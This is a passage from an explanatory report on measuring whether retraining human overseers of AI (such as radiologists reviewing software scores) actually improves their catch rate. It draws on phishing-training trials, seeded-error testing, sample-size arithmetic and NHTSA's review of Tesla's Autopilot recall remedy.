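A course can teach people when to stop and check as well as what to look for. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students and staff at a university. Some received mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and think about a request before acting on it. Others received more rules for spotting phishing, or no training. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for a fake email than either of the other groups. Ten days is too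 short to show a lasting change, but the result is a reason to have people practise stopping to check, as well as teaching them more warning signs.

The best evidence on refreshers also comes from phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), cite studies in which people's security quiz scores rose after training but returned to their earlier level within four or five months, and another in which the improvement disappeared after one month. Lain and Jost found that phishing training worked mainly as a periodic reminder of the threat, since employees seldom read the material. Short, frequent refreshers may therefore work better than a long annual course, although a reminder cannot teach a radiologist to recognise a bleed if they never learned how.

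Overseers also need time to apply what they learn. If the course teaches radiologists to spend two more minutes on each emergency scan that gets a low score, and a shift includes 15 such scans, the hospital has to give them an extra half hour per shift.

### What to measure

Attendance records and quiz scores can show that someone took a course and can give the right answer when asked, but not what they do after dozens of scans on a busy shift. Ho and colleagues studied UC San Diego Health, a hospital system where about 84% of employees were up to date with their compulsory annual security training at any given time. How recently employees had taken the training made no significant difference to whether they clicked on a fake phishing email.

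A report on a course for overseers of AI should give the two figures that matter most, the catch rate and the number of wrongful overrides, in which the overseer overturns a correct output. Both are needed because overseers can catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious. To count wrongful overrides, the hospital can have a specialist review a random sample of the scans on which radiologists overruled the software. The specialist should not know which answer came from the software.

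The catch rate is harder to measure and usually requires seeded errors.

### Seeding errors

To seed an error, the hospital takes an old scan with a confirmed bleed that the software missed, removes the patient's details and puts it in the ordinary queue with its original low score. If a radiologist signs it off as normal, the hospital records a miss and removes the report before anyone acts on it.

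Telling radiologists immediately that they missed a seeded error is good training but interferes with the measurement, because people learn from the test itself. In the UC San Diego study, employees in the comparison group who clicked on a fake phishing email saw only an ordinary error page. A hospital could similarly withhold feedback until the measurement is over.

Seeding involves deception, so overseers should know that it happens, though not when. UC San Diego Health told employees that it would run phishing simulations, but not when, and assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. Its security, legal and research compliance teams approved the work. Ho and colleagues note that such tests can still cause stress and fatigue. If managers use seeded errors to discipline people, staff have a reason to share descriptions of the test cases, which makes the measurement useless.

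Some errors are too dangerous to seed. A false facial recognition match could send detectives to an innocent person's door. A hospital that seeds scans must make sure nobody prepares an operating theatre for a patient who does not exist. Seeded scans also take radiologists' time away from real patients. At four minutes each, 290 scans take about 19 hours.

The results may also overstate how well the overseers catch errors. Seeding makes errors more common than usual, which keeps people alert, and it can only test the kinds of error that the hospital already knows about. The catch rate will also be wrong if the mix of easy and difficult cases differs from that of the software's real errors.

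Technical faults can spoil the data. In two separate months at UC San Diego Health, email filters intercepted nearly all the test messages for part of the comparison group. Microsoft's security software also opened some of the links automatically, which could have been counted as employees' mistakes. The researchers excluded the affected data. A hospital should check that seeded scans reach the queue and that its log records what the radiologist did.

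### How many seeded errors it takes

Small tests cannot reliably distinguish a real improvement from luck. If *p₁* is the share of errors that overseers miss before the fix and *p₂* the share they miss afterwards, an approximate formula is:

**seeded errors needed in each period = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The number 7.84 comes from the common standards of 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size if it is real) and 5% significance (a 5% chance of finding a difference when nothing has changed). For a fall in missed errors from 30% to 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 seeded errors before the fix and another 290 after it.

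| Share of errors missed, before and after | Seeded errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 30% to 15% | About 120 |
| 30% to 20% | About 290 |
| 30% to 25% | About 1,250 |

A department that reads 10,000 scans a year could seed 290 errors by adding about 24 a month, or one in every 35 scans. The formula treats every seeded error as independent, but if ten radiologists read 29 each, one unusually careful person affects 29 results. The department would therefore need more than 290 errors to be as certain as the formula implies. The hospital should also divide its seeded scans randomly between the two periods so that neither gets the easier ones.

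These numbers make it hard to check whether retraining a single person worked. At one seeded error per shift, a radiologist would need 290 shifts, more than a year of work, to complete one period. A hospital can therefore hardly ever show that a course changed one radiologist's catch rate by ten points, only that the radiologist took it. It can test a technical block much faster, because an engineer can submit some scans of each untested type and check whether the software withholds its score.

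A baseline takes a long time to collect, and the hospital cannot wait a year to make changes after a serious failure. Seeding a few errors every month before anything has gone wrong is therefore worthwhile.

Many organisations instead declare success because the failure has not happened again. Suppose the software makes 50 errors after the training and radiologists catch all of them. If they still missed a share *p* of errors, the chance of catching all 50 would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This is 5% when *p* is 5.8%, so a true miss rate of nearly 6% is still plausible. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, here 50, gives roughly the same limit.

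Each AI error counts as a trial, not each scan. If the software misses a bleed once every 20 shifts on average, a radiologist will need about 1,000 shifts to encounter 50 of these errors. Three months without an incident, or about 60 shifts, is weak evidence that the training worked. A radiologist who still misses 30% of the software's errors has about a 40% chance of missing none in that time.

### Regression to the mean and comparison groups

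Organisations usually order training after an unusually bad result, and such results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, with or without training. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose ten radiologists each miss 30% of errors in the long run, and their hospital tests each of them on 20 seeded errors. They should miss six on average, but by chance the one with the worst result will probably miss nine or more. Suppose that person misses nine. The hospital retrains them, and they miss six of the next 20. Their measured miss rate has fallen from 45% to 30%, although the training had no effect.

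A comparison group helps prevent this mistake. The hospital can draw lots to decide which radiologists take the course first and measure everyone over the same period. If the trained group's miss rate falls from 30% to 20% while the untrained group's falls from 30% to 26%, the best estimate of the course's effect is six percentage points instead of ten. The untrained group may have improved because they heard about the incident, or because an update made the errors easier to see.

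Randomly splitting ten people can still produce two groups of very different ability. Several hospitals that use the same software could test the training more reliably by pooling their results and randomly choosing which departments train first. Staff in the other departments lose little by waiting if nobody yet knows whether the course works, and they can take it later if it does.

### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

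The UC San Diego study is a good model of how to test retraining on a large scale, although it did not involve AI oversight. The organisation randomly divided about 19,800 employees into five groups of roughly 3,950 and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. When people in four of the groups clicked on the link, they saw one of four kinds of lesson. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just received. The fifth group got no lesson.

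Employees also received the emails in different orders, because some emails were much more tempting than others. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. If everyone had received the holiday email first and the password email last, clicks would have fallen by more than 90% even if the training had taught them nothing.

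| Subject of the email | Clicked, no lessons | Clicked, four groups with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

On average, the groups with lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. The study was large enough to show that this difference was probably real, but a real effect can still be too small to be useful. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, and an attacker may need only one employee to click. An organisation should decide before a trial how large an improvement would justify the cost of the training.

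The lessons had little chance to work, because more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who left one unfinished, but people who finish a lesson may already be more careful. Ho and colleagues argue that the lesson itself probably helped, since people who finished a page of text showed no such benefit. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to complete the exercise could settle this.

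A comparison group can also reveal harm that an employer would miss if it trained everyone. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier large experiment, found that 801 people in the group offered voluntary training clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the group without it.

We can learn little from either experiment about a practical course for radiologists, because reading email is a side task for most employees and the lessons were web pages that they could close. The UC San Diego study also recorded no equivalent of wrongful overrides, so nobody knows whether the lessons made people ignore genuine messages about their holidays. An organisation should still copy that study's design, which included random assignment, an untrained group, test cases of known difficulty, and a measure of what people did in their normal work.

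### The Tesla Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla issued a recall that used a different kind of fix, software to make drivers supervise the car more closely. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and matches the speed of the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road constantly, so the driver is the human overseer. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had investigated crashes in which drivers relied on Autopilot too much. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. NHTSA concluded that, in some circumstances, Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

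Tesla recalled about two million cars. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that the company did not agree with the regulator's findings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy, a five-part software update.

| Problem | Tesla's change | Does it work without the driver's attention? |
|---|---|---|
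| Drivers may not notice that steering assistance has switched off | An optional setting that also switches off speed control, so that the car slows noticeably | The slowdown is automatic, but the driver has to choose the setting and take over |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls such as signals | No |
| Drivers may stop watching as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | No |
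| Drivers may stop watching later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot | Yes, but only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts are easy to overlook | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models | No |

Most of these changes warn or monitor the driver, so they still depend on the driver's attention, which had already failed. A stronger fix for the second problem would have been to stop Autopilot from switching on where it was not designed to work. Fortune (2024) quotes Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving, as saying that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

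NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, about four months after the recall. By then it had identified 20 crashes of cars with the update. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. Six involved loss of control on slippery roads, and five happened after drivers accidentally switched off the steering assistance while speed control stayed on. The optional setting addresses the last type, but it was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could turn it off even while driving. NHTSA also tested the warnings with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when they began before and after the update.

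The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash, but not whether it lowered the crash rate, which depends on the distance driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked what reduction in crashes Tesla had predicted, whether Tesla had tested the changes on people, and why it had later altered the sensitivity of one of the attention checks. A deployer could ask similar questions of any developer that announces a fix.

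Cars without the update could have served as a comparison group, but they soon became scarce. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 90% of the cars by its first report, in May 2024, and almost 99% by January 2026. Like attendance figures for a training course, these figures show that the fix was delivered, but not that drivers paid more attention. If Tesla had sent the update in random order over several weeks, it could have compared how often drivers ignored warnings with and without it. It probably couldn't have compared crash rates, because crashes are too rare.

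Later changes make the effect even harder to isolate. Tesla released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, so a fall in crashes might have nothing to do with the alerts. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped including Autopilot in new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America in January 2026. Buyers who want steering assistance must now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that the inquiry's questions about Autopilot do not cover. Autopilot crashes could therefore decline simply because fewer new cars have it.

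A copy of NHTSA's list in RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations* shows the inquiry as still open. The copy is undated but includes cases from November 2024, so NHTSA had not decided by then whether the remedy was adequate.

### When to reopen a closed case

The people who chose a fix have little reason to look for evidence that it failed. Before closing a case, an organisation should write down what evidence would justify reopening it and let someone who did not choose the fix make that decision.

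The clearest sign that a fix has not worked is the same failure happening again. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a software update that was supposed to stop Waymo's driverless cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the update. That is enough to justify another look, though it does not prove the update was useless, since the cars may have driven much further after it than before. The case also shows that fixes that don't depend on an overseer need checking too. In October, NHTSA reopened the question of rear-view cameras freezing in some Ford trucks after five complaints from owners and further reports from Ford.

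Failures just outside the fix's scope are another reason to reopen a case. Manufacturers of electric trucks and buses kept widening their recalls over loose parts in battery packs, and one recall grew from 19 packs to 107. If the hospital blocks the score for patients with metal implants and then finds a missed bleed in a patient with a different device, it may have defined the problem too narrowly.

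The number of recurrences needed to trigger further action should depend on how serious the failures are. NHTSA closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that moves parked cars by remote control, despite about 100 reported crashes, because the crashes happened at low speed and injured nobody (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). One recurrence should be enough when a missed bleed harms a patient.

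A hospital that keeps seeding errors can also set a numerical trigger for reopening the case. Suppose training has reduced the miss rate to 20%, and the hospital seeds 24 errors a month. It could reopen the case whenever radiologists miss nine or more in a month. If the miss rate stayed at 20%, this would happen by chance about once in 28 months. If the rate went back to 30%, there would be about an 85% chance of reaching the trigger within six months. A lower threshold would detect the relapse sooner but cause more false alarms. The hospital also needs a separate limit for wrongful overrides.

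A case should be reopened after changes such as a new software version, a longer queue, or any decision to loosen a technical limit or cancel refresher training, even if no one has missed anything yet. It should also be reopened if the developer misses the deadline for a stronger fix, because the hospital accepted training only as a temporary measure.
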